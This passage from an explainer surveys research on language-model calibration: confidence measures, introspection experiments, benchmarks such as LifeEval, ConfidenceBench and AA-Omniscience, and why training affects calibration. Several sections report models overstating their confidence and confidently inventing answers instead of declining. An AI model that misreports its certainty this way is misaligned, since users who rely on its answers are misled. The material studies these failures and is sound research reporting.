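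P(True) fails when the error that produced the answer also affects the judgement. A model that learned a strong association between "Sydney" and "capital of Australia" in training may propose Sydney and then judge that answer to be true.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict the probability that they would know the answer to a question, before proposing one. This probability, called P(IK) for "I know", applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so it better fits a case like Maria's. It rose, as it should, when the researchers added a relevant source text to the prompt or a hint to a maths problem. The ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where P(IK) was poorly calibrated.

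### Confidence before and after answering

P(IK) and P(True) are estimates of different probabilities. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, spell out the difference for models that reason before they answer. At the start, a model can estimate only

P(correct | question),

its chance of solving the problem. Once it has finished, it can estimate

P(correct | question, reasoning, answer),

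the chance that this particular answer is right.

Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and succeeds six times. Before each attempt, the best confidence is 0.75. Afterwards, a perfect judge would give 1 to the six right answers and 0 to the two wrong ones, which also averages 0.75. The confidence before the attempts can therefore be exactly right without helping anyone identify the two failures.

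CALIBER trains a model to write down both figures. It rewards the early figure for being close to the share of attempts that succeeded, and the late figure for being close to 1 if that particular attempt succeeded or 0 if it failed. To test whether this pairing matters, Finlay and colleagues trained other copies with the two targets swapped. They trained two models on maths problems and tested them on three sets of other questions. The late figure had a lower ECE with the matching target in all six comparisons. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the larger model's ECE was 0.025 with the matching target and 0.143 with the swapped one. On maths problems, the smaller model did slightly better with the swapped targets (0.024 against 0.028), but the maths scores are weaker evidence because the researchers had used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report.

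The models' confidence also moved in the right direction as they worked. On the three other sets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 4.97 percentage points from its early figure to its late one when the answer was right, and fell by an average of 3.61 points when the answer was wrong. The reasoning had given the model some information about its mistakes, though a drop of under four points would rarely change what a user does.

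### Agreement among repeated answers

A researcher can also ask a model the same question many times and see how far the answers agree. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but each extra answer takes more compute. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the best-known version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They designed it to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that may well change if the question is asked again.

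Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It writes "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" once, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. The next step is to group answers that mean the same thing, using a language model that checks whether one answer implies another. Canberra then has seven answers, Sydney two and Melbourne one. Entropy measures how spread out the groups are:

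H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

H would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each meant something different. Without the grouping step, the three wordings of Canberra would count as different answers, and H would be 1.47. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level measures, both in answers to questions and in longer texts.

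Semantic entropy does not depend on which group of answers is correct. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of 0, the same as one that answers "Canberra" every time. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, call a model like the first "stably wrong", as opposed to one whose wrong answers are scattered. They found both patterns when they sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta.

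Li and colleagues then trained models to state a confidence that reflects this difference. When all the sampled answers are wrong and none is a refusal, their target is

0.25 × (1 − H / ln 10).

The target is 0.25 for ten identical wrong answers and 0 for ten different wrong ones. This suits the standard Yona and colleagues propose, because a model that always answers "Sydney" is more settled on its answer than one that gives a new city each time. Under the standard of Michael and colleagues, the target would be 0 in both cases.

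### Where a stated confidence comes from

Stated confidence can be obtained just by asking the model, so it is available even for models that companies keep closed. But the stated figure may have little to do with anything inside the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The same models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better, so the models contained useful information that their stated confidence did not reflect.

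*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced where Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google, computes the confidence it states. Gemma is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The model had mostly worked out the rating at the line break straight after the answer, before it processed the request, so it was evaluating its answer without being asked to.

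In one test, they copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. In another, they stopped the model from drawing directly on the question and answer when it wrote its rating. This had no more effect than a control intervention, as one would expect if the model was retrieving a rating it had already formed.

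The stated confidence reflected more than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence was no better at identifying errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

### Probes, and what a model learns about its own accuracy

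A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that turns a model's activations into an estimate. To make one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations, and choose the weights that best predict whether the model is right. They can then apply the formula to the model's activations on new questions. This requires access to the activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong.

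A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could read correctness and confidence from the activations at several points in the text, but altering those activations did not change the confidence the model stated. In Rosa's terms, a probe that succeeds at such a point has found information in the system, but this does not show that the system is uncertain.

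Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what a model learns when researchers train it to predict its own accuracy. They used ten small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. For each question they measured two things. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Output consistency was how strongly its probability was concentrated on one option, right or wrong:

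output consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. H is then about 0.17 and output consistency is about 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, accuracy is only 0.01.

Yax and colleagues trained a copy of each model, with a probe attached, to predict accuracy before answering. They kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training data and tested the copies on those. Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, which is almost none. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every set of questions. (The comparison is not quite like for like, because the first figure comes from a written percentage and the second from a probe.)

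The training rewarded only accurate predictions of accuracy, but on academic and medical questions the predictions followed output consistency more closely than accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence on medical questions had a correlation of 0.94 with output consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was lower largely because, on many questions, the model nearly always picked the same wrong option but still predicted high accuracy. It never predicted less than 25%, the score it would get by guessing among four options.

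In arithmetic the pattern reversed, and the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency. The test questions there were multiplications by a one-digit number, which resembled the training questions, a mix of harder multiplications and additions and subtractions of one-digit numbers. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on academic or medical questions, the predictions again tracked output consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions resembled accuracy when a question was similar in meaning to the training questions, and moved closer to output consistency as that similarity decreased.

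Models began to track output consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to new subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and on academic and medical questions they did so only for the questions in the training set. Yax and colleagues compare this to the difference between first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can tell from its own state how settled it is on an answer to any question, but it has to learn from its record which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong, as an outside observer would.

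If this is right, training a model to predict its own accuracy does little to protect against its most consistent errors in unfamiliar subjects. A model may be as confident in a false claim as in a true one, in which case nothing in its state distinguishes the two. Repeated sampling does not expose these errors either, because the model gives the same answer each time. People may be in a similar position. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's confidence in their visual judgements followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

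The result comes from small models that answered without reasoning first. A model that works through a problem may sometimes notice an error it would otherwise repeat. The training also left the copies unable to answer questions, so Yax and colleagues built predictors of the original models rather than models that can both answer questions and express doubt about their answers.

### Signals that make a model decline

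In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether the model answers a question. The mechanism involves features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept. Chat prompts activate features that represent being unable to answer, so the model declines by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress this default, and the model answers. By altering these features, the researchers could make the model act as though it knew things it did not, or the reverse.

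This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The researchers found some evidence of this when the model had to name a paper by a particular author. The author's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the default, so the model invented a title.

Another team found similar signals in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The signals were present before the model's chat training, and altering them changed whether the chat version declined to answer. Chat training apparently repurposed them.

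Like Maria's uncertainty, the default to decline does not depend on having a candidate answer in mind. It is less clear whether it amounts to self-knowledge. The Anthropic researchers thought the model might only be making a plausible guess from the name about what it was likely to know. They also presented cases where their method had worked, and said there were many where it had not.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether graded confidence has the effects that Rosa requires. They gave 500 four-option questions to Gemma 3 27B, with a fifth option for not answering. Using other questions, they subtracted the model's average activations when its confidence was low from its average activations when its confidence was high. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it answer more often, and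 subtracting it made it answer less often. As the abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

A weakness of this design is that the researchers sorted questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option not to answer. The difference they computed may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain. If so, it is no surprise that changing it changes abstention. Their statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

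A separate experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, avoids this problem, although it shows only a correlation. The researchers measured the model's confidence on 1,000 questions before giving it the option not to answer. That confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later abstain than the difficulty of the questions was. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Together, the two experiments make it likely that these models' confidence influences their behavior in some of the ways uncertainty influences people's, unlike the 85% in Rosa's example.

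### Self-knowledge or imitation

When a model writes "I'm not sure about this", it may be reporting something about its own state, or it may be writing what people tend to write in similar contexts. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the second possibility in detail. We can't tell which is happening from the accuracy of the model's hedges alone. People hedge more about obscure subjects, so a model that imitated them would too, and those are the subjects it is more likely to be wrong about.

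Sceptics therefore look for privileged access, such as a person's ability to know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an apparent case that failed under further testing. After writing a sentence, a model seemed able to report its own temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. But when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as accurately.

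Evidence from self-prediction is harder to interpret. A model trained to predict its own behaviour does so better than a different model trained to predict that same behaviour. Critics reply that models are good at predicting any model similar to them, and that a model is most similar to itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that a model benefits from having the same learned concepts as the model it predicts when that model is itself, but does not take these results to show that the model monitors its own processing.

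*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a cleverer test, in which researchers trained models to make choices using random weights for the options' attributes, then asked them in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models could not guess the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or infer them from their earlier choices, which they could not see. Their reports still had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the training. However, the training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences that the model later retrieved, much as a person might remember being told that they are stubborn.

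Other researchers change a model's internal state and check whether its report changes too. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered the activations at one place in a text without changing the visible words, then asked the model whether anyone had interfered and, if so, where. It also altered components inside the model and found some that influenced these reports, which supports a causal link from the internal state to the report. Models' reports about their reasons have been less reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models used hints about the answer but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time, and concludes that the evidence for privileged access is mixed.

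The experiments of Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues are strong evidence that stated confidence is not pure imitation, at least in the models they tested. Moving activations from one question to another carried the confidence with them, which should not happen if stated confidence depended only on how people write about a given kind of question. The results do not establish privileged access, though. The state after the answer seems to evaluate how well the answer fits the question, and another model that read both might do that equally well. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues leave open whether this counts as introspection in a stronger sense.

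Both readings can be partly true. A model has to learn from human writing which words express doubt, but which of those words it uses can still depend on its own internal state. The small models that state near-maximum confidence almost every time are closer to imitation, since their wording barely varies with their internal information. The wording of Gemma 3 27B does vary with an internal state.

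## How well current models report their confidence

A model's stated confidence can vary with its internal state, as Gemma 3 27B's does, and still be a poor guide to its accuracy. Most tested models were overconfident, but the error varies widely between models, and on easy questions they are often underconfident.

### The nine-point gap

In Michael and colleagues' study, the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. They gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions: true-or-false trivia, science trivia, logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, reading comprehension from the SAT, ready-made answers to judge as true or invented, and LifeEval, the test about age at death.

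The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging whether an answer was invented. They were underconfident on the science trivia and the SAT passages, where they did very well. The one exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

The researchers dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. This may have made the models look more confident than they were. The researchers also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

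### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in many ways besides difficulty, so comparing them cannot show how difficulty affects confidence. LifeEval keeps the form of the question fixed and makes it harder just by narrowing the margin of error, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

Life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess g and a margin r it is

P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over the ages i from g − r to g + r,

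where Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Nobody can look up the age at which an unspecified person will die, so LifeEval is closer to forecasting than a trivia quiz is, although the models may have seen the life tables in training.

As the margin widened from one year to twenty, the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%, but the models' average confidence rose only from 34.2% to 80.5%. The models were therefore overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest.

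Psychologists call underconfidence on easy tests and overconfidence on hard ones the hard-easy effect, and have documented it in people since the 1970s. Some explanations of human overconfidence cite motives, such as the wish to think well of oneself. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, regression to the mean, which requires no motive. Suppose a model gets 90% of an easy test right and 50% of a hard one, but its confidence reflects only half of that difference. It might then report 80% confidence on the easy test and 60% on the hard one. Its confidence is ten points too low on the first and ten points too high on the second, although its average of 70% across both tests is correct. Any confidence that tracks difficulty imperfectly will tend to produce this pattern.

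LifeEval is a good test of the effect because the margin sets the difficulty in advance. If researchers instead labelled a question hard because many models got it wrong, some ordinary questions would be labelled hard only because the models were unlucky, which alone would make the models look overconfident on them.

The size of the effect differed greatly between models. Michael and colleagues measured it with a slope, the amount that overconfidence rises for each unit fall in the best achievable accuracy. For a model that guesses well, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with the true probability, and a slope of 1 means that confidence does not fall at all.

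| Model | Type | Average true probability | Average confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

Claude Haiku 3 reported about the same confidence however hard the question was. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its confidence almost fully for difficulty, so the hard-easy effect is not inevitable in a language model. The average ECE was 0.037 across the five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.150 across the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

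All eleven models guessed about equally well (the average true probability of their guesses ranged from 48.4% to 54.5%, with a ceiling of 56.8%), so better guesses explain little of the difference in ECE. Reasoning may not explain it either, because the chat group included the two Llama models and Claude Haiku 3, which are smaller or older than most of the reasoning models, and the researchers also told the chat models to think step by step.

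The hard-easy effect also means that the nine-point average gap depends on the mix of questions. The same eleven models would have looked underconfident on a test made up of science trivia and SAT passages. Older results from *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) fit the same pattern. GPT-4o got 35% right on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, with an ECE of 0.45. On the easier TriviaQA, it got 90% right, with an ECE of 0.07.

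### ConfidenceBench

Public test questions can end up in a model's training text, which may raise both its accuracy and its confidence. For *Confidence Bench* (July 2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 new multiple-choice questions and kept them private. They tested fifteen models three times each, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1.

The questions come in four groups of fifty. One is about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another requires exact arithmetic. A third requires recalling a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The last group is "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

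Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Of the fifteen models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, and five scored worse than the guesser.

That last comparison is harsh because the honest guesser is wrong three times in four, and outcomes that lopsided are fairly easy to predict. When a model is right about 60% of the time, its results are closer to a coin toss and so harder to predict. A fairer baseline is the lazy forecaster, who knows the model's overall accuracy a and reports it for every answer, which gives a Brier score of a(1 − a).

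| Test-taker | Accuracy | Brier score | Lazy forecaster with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
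| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Of the five models that lost to the honest guesser, Claude Opus 4.1 clearly beat its lazy forecaster, three roughly matched theirs, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than its own. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

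The two leaders in the table have the same Brier score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score owes more to accuracy and Claude Opus 4.6's owes more to reporting lower confidence when it was wrong.

On the unknowable questions, models usually reported 25% confidence, which is right for a pure guess among four options, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that they answered correctly far more often than that. The models were underconfident, though perhaps partly because of how the questions were written. Nobody should do much better than one in four on a truly unknowable question, so the correct options were probably easier to guess than the author intended. A model that reports 25% here has judged its knowledge correctly but missed a clue in the wording.

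The human volunteer had one minute per question and internet access. The volunteer's ECE was 0.053, lower than any model's. But this was only one person, so the result is very weak evidence of how models compare with people in general.

### Comparing models of different accuracy

The lazy forecaster adjusts for each model's accuracy separately. Most published rankings don't adjust for accuracy at all and just compare models' ECEs. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Suppose two models report 0.9 confidence in every answer, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.3, so the first looks much better calibrated, although both express confidence in exactly the same way. In general, when a model always reports the same confidence q and its accuracy a is lower than q, its ECE is q − a, so each extra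 percentage point of accuracy lowers the ECE by 0.01.

When Chhikara turned the SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, GPT-4o mini's expected calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.32. The model's accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, which accounts for almost all of this apparent improvement in calibration. Its average confidence must have stayed at around 80%.

Yang and colleagues propose a framework called ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), which compares two models in three ways:

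- On the same outcomes. Only questions that both models got right or both got wrong count.
- At the same accuracy. The more accurate model's right answers count for less and its wrong answers for more, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
- On the same answers. Both models judge one pool of candidate answers, including each other's.

In the example, the second method gives the better model's right answers a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and its wrong answers a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The model's weighted accuracy is then 60% and its ECE is 0.3, so its apparent advantage disappears.

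Yang and colleagues applied ACE to open-weight models on five sets of questions. They compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, and also compared Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models with more and less thinking before the answer. They measured confidence using stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among repeated answers. The correction often changed which model scored better. Between small and large models, the share of comparisons that reversed ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the method and the source of the confidence, and between thinking and non-thinking models it reached 65%. So part of the advantage that earlier work credited to size or thinking came from more correct answers.

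Matching accuracy introduces a distortion, so these numbers do not establish that larger models are worse at judging their own answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6. After reweighting to 60% accuracy, the first model has an ECE of 0.2, because its reported confidence of 0.8 is compared with the reweighted accuracy of 60% instead of its actual accuracy of 80%.

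Someone deciding whether to trust a model's confidence figures on a certain kind of question needs its ordinary ECE on those questions. But testing whether thinking improves a model's self-assessment, and not just its answers, requires a control for accuracy. LifeEval nearly provides this without reweighting, because its models guessed about equally well, and its reasoning models were much better calibrated. ACE's thinking comparisons have the advantage of using the same model family on both sides. Based on the two studies, reasoning probably improves self-assessment on some tasks, but by less than the uncorrected scores suggest.

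### Asking about effort and ability

Asking a model about something other than its confidence may be more useful. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, attempt 38 kinds of task. The models then rated, from 1 to 10, their confidence, the effort the task took, their ability to do it, their understanding of it, and more emotional matters such as how pleasant it was. The researchers then checked how well each rating separated right answers from wrong ones.

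For most models, ratings of effort or ability did this better than ratings of confidence. On the harder tasks, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 6.7 points of AUROC (on a 100-point scale) for closed models and 8.9 points for open ones. These gaps are somewhat overstated because the researchers picked each model's best rating after seeing the results. Ratings of qualities such as pleasantness added almost nothing.

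Effort was most informative on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. On tasks that mainly require recalling a fact, ability and confidence were more often the better measures, which makes sense because a model can retrieve a wrong fact as easily as a right one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether a model's effort ratings only reflect how hard the question looks. When they controlled for difficulty ratings from an outside source, the model's ratings kept most of their predictive value. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings depend on the model as well as the question.

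The study also reports that effort ratings are better calibrated than confidence, but this is weaker evidence. The models rated their effort out of ten, so the researchers had to convert each score into a probability of being right, and the calibration error depends partly on the conversion.

### Declining to answer

Many users never see a confidence figure, so abstention, where the model says that it doesn't know, is often the only report of uncertainty they get. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on many kinds of unanswerable question and, according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, found that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining and lead it to invent answers confidently. If so, the same kind of training can accompany both better figures on LifeEval and worse judgement about when to abstain.

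Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried to improve abstention by having models reflect before they answered. On the harder tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it answered. This rose to 35.2% if it first considered its confidence, 39.4% if it considered the effort required, and 41.5% if it considered confidence, effort and ability together. Gemini 3 Flash hardly improved, going from 52.4% to 53.2% at best. Gemini's ratings before each task did help predict failure, but it seldom declined the questions it would get wrong.

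The most current figures on abstention come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining costs nothing. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

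wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate is the share of its failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to give one. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% and an accuracy of 53%, the highest of any model tested. The model gave a wrong answer to 88% of the remaining 47%, or about 41% of all the questions.

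In autumn 2026 the rates of leading models ranged very widely:

- GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI): 59%
- Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic): 50%
- Gemini 4 Carbon (Google): 11%
- Gemini 4 Argon (Google): 4%

A model with a high rate can still answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is accurate.

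The overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, shows the trade-off. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with their hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus therefore gave six more right answers per hundred questions, but also twelve more wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and scored 46, so it got 22% wrong. A lawyer who checks every answer might still prefer Fable, but Carbon would be safer for someone who checks none.

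Under the scoring rule, an answer with a probability p of being right has an expected gain of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half. A perfectly calibrated model that maximized its expected score would therefore still have a hallucination rate above zero, because it would answer at 60% confidence and be wrong four times in ten on those questions.

Models have improved on this test, though unevenly. When it launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13. A year later the leading score was 54, on a version without the questions that the company had removed because they had become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's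 rate of 59% comes from the newer set of questions, so it is not strictly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's. Anthropic's rate rose by 14 points to 50% with Claude Opus 5 in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes the rise to the model answering more often when it is uncertain.

### Using the reported figure

Subtracting nine points from every confidence figure to correct for overconfidence would often make the figures less accurate. On LifeEval's easiest questions, where the models were underconfident, it would move the figures further from the models' actual accuracy. On the hardest questions, it would remove only about a third of the error. A useful correction has to account for how hard the question is for the model, which is what a user hoped to learn from the confidence figure.

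Models' stated confidences also look more precise than they are. On LifeEval, 91.4% of those from chat models and 61.1% of those from reasoning models were multiples of five. People round the same way, so a reader may not notice that "85%" stands for a broad range.

Michael and colleagues argue that people who cannot tell when a model needs checking must either watch it constantly or stop using it. They also cite research on computing students as evidence that users often rely on models heavily and without question, so many seem to do neither in practice. A well-calibrated confidence figure would do little to help those users unless they also acted differently when it was low.

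## Why models guess and overstate, and how training can change it

Pretraining tends to make the probabilities a language model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. Later training often makes that match worse. Neither stage teaches a model to state a level of confidence that matches its accuracy unless developers reward it for doing so.

### Calibration as a by-product of pretraining

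Pretraining lowers a model's log loss on each token of text. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best possible model would give every token its true probability of coming next. Real models fall short of that, but they can still be calibrated, which requires only that no simple correction to their probabilities would lower the loss further.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that has 70% confidence in its favourite answer on certain questions but gets only 60% of them right. Suppose the model lowered the favourite's probability to 0.6 and scaled up all the others to fill the gap. Its average log loss on those questions would fall by

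0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

A model should learn a correction this simple during pretraining, which should close the gap. However, the correction fits the model to its training text, which can be wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised if models were poorly calibrated on questions about common misconceptions.

The argument is harder to apply to meanings than to tokens, because one answer has many wordings. To make every wording of the answer "Paris" less likely, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onward, which requires estimating how likely it is to give that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a pretrained model will be calibrated over meanings when it can easily estimate, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it cannot identify the right answer.

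They tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia and maths, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones.

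Step-by-step reasoning removed this calibration on maths problems. The theory predicts this, because a model usually can't tell what its answer will be until it has done the working. Less predictably, the pretrained models became underconfident. On school maths problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others.

Models trained further to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated. The third, trained further on pairs of better and worse answers without a proper scoring rule, was significantly miscalibrated. This is only one family of models, but OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed a similar result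 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's calibration curve lay close to the diagonal, but the curve after reinforcement learning (training by rewards) did not.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that calibration over meanings is equivalent to the absence of a certain kind of loss-reducing correction, but it is still a conjecture that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn. The theory also covers only sampled answers, not stated confidence, which can be poorly calibrated even in a pretrained model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B to write down its confidence on a set of difficult questions, and its ECE was 0.53.

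### Facts that appear only once

A pretrained model can be well calibrated and still state falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, which here means producing a plausible falsehood. Its example is who ate what for lunch, but the birthday example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is easier to follow.

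If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear exactly once, a statement removed at random would have no other copy in the text 20% of the time. The next birthday statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model whose probabilities match the text has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that aren't in it. Nothing in the text shows which of these are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements, so about one in five of the birthdays the model writes will be wrong.

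In general,

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The corrections shrink as the training text grows and as the ratio of possible falsehoods to truths rises. The miscalibration term is needed because a miscalibrated model can avoid falsehoods. If a model only repeated birthdays from its training text, it would assign zero probability to statements that make up 20% of new text. Its miscalibration would then be 0.2, and the guaranteed minimum share of false statements would be zero.

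Kalai and Vempala's proof makes several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors, and each document states at most one fact.
- The documents are independent samples from a source that does not change.
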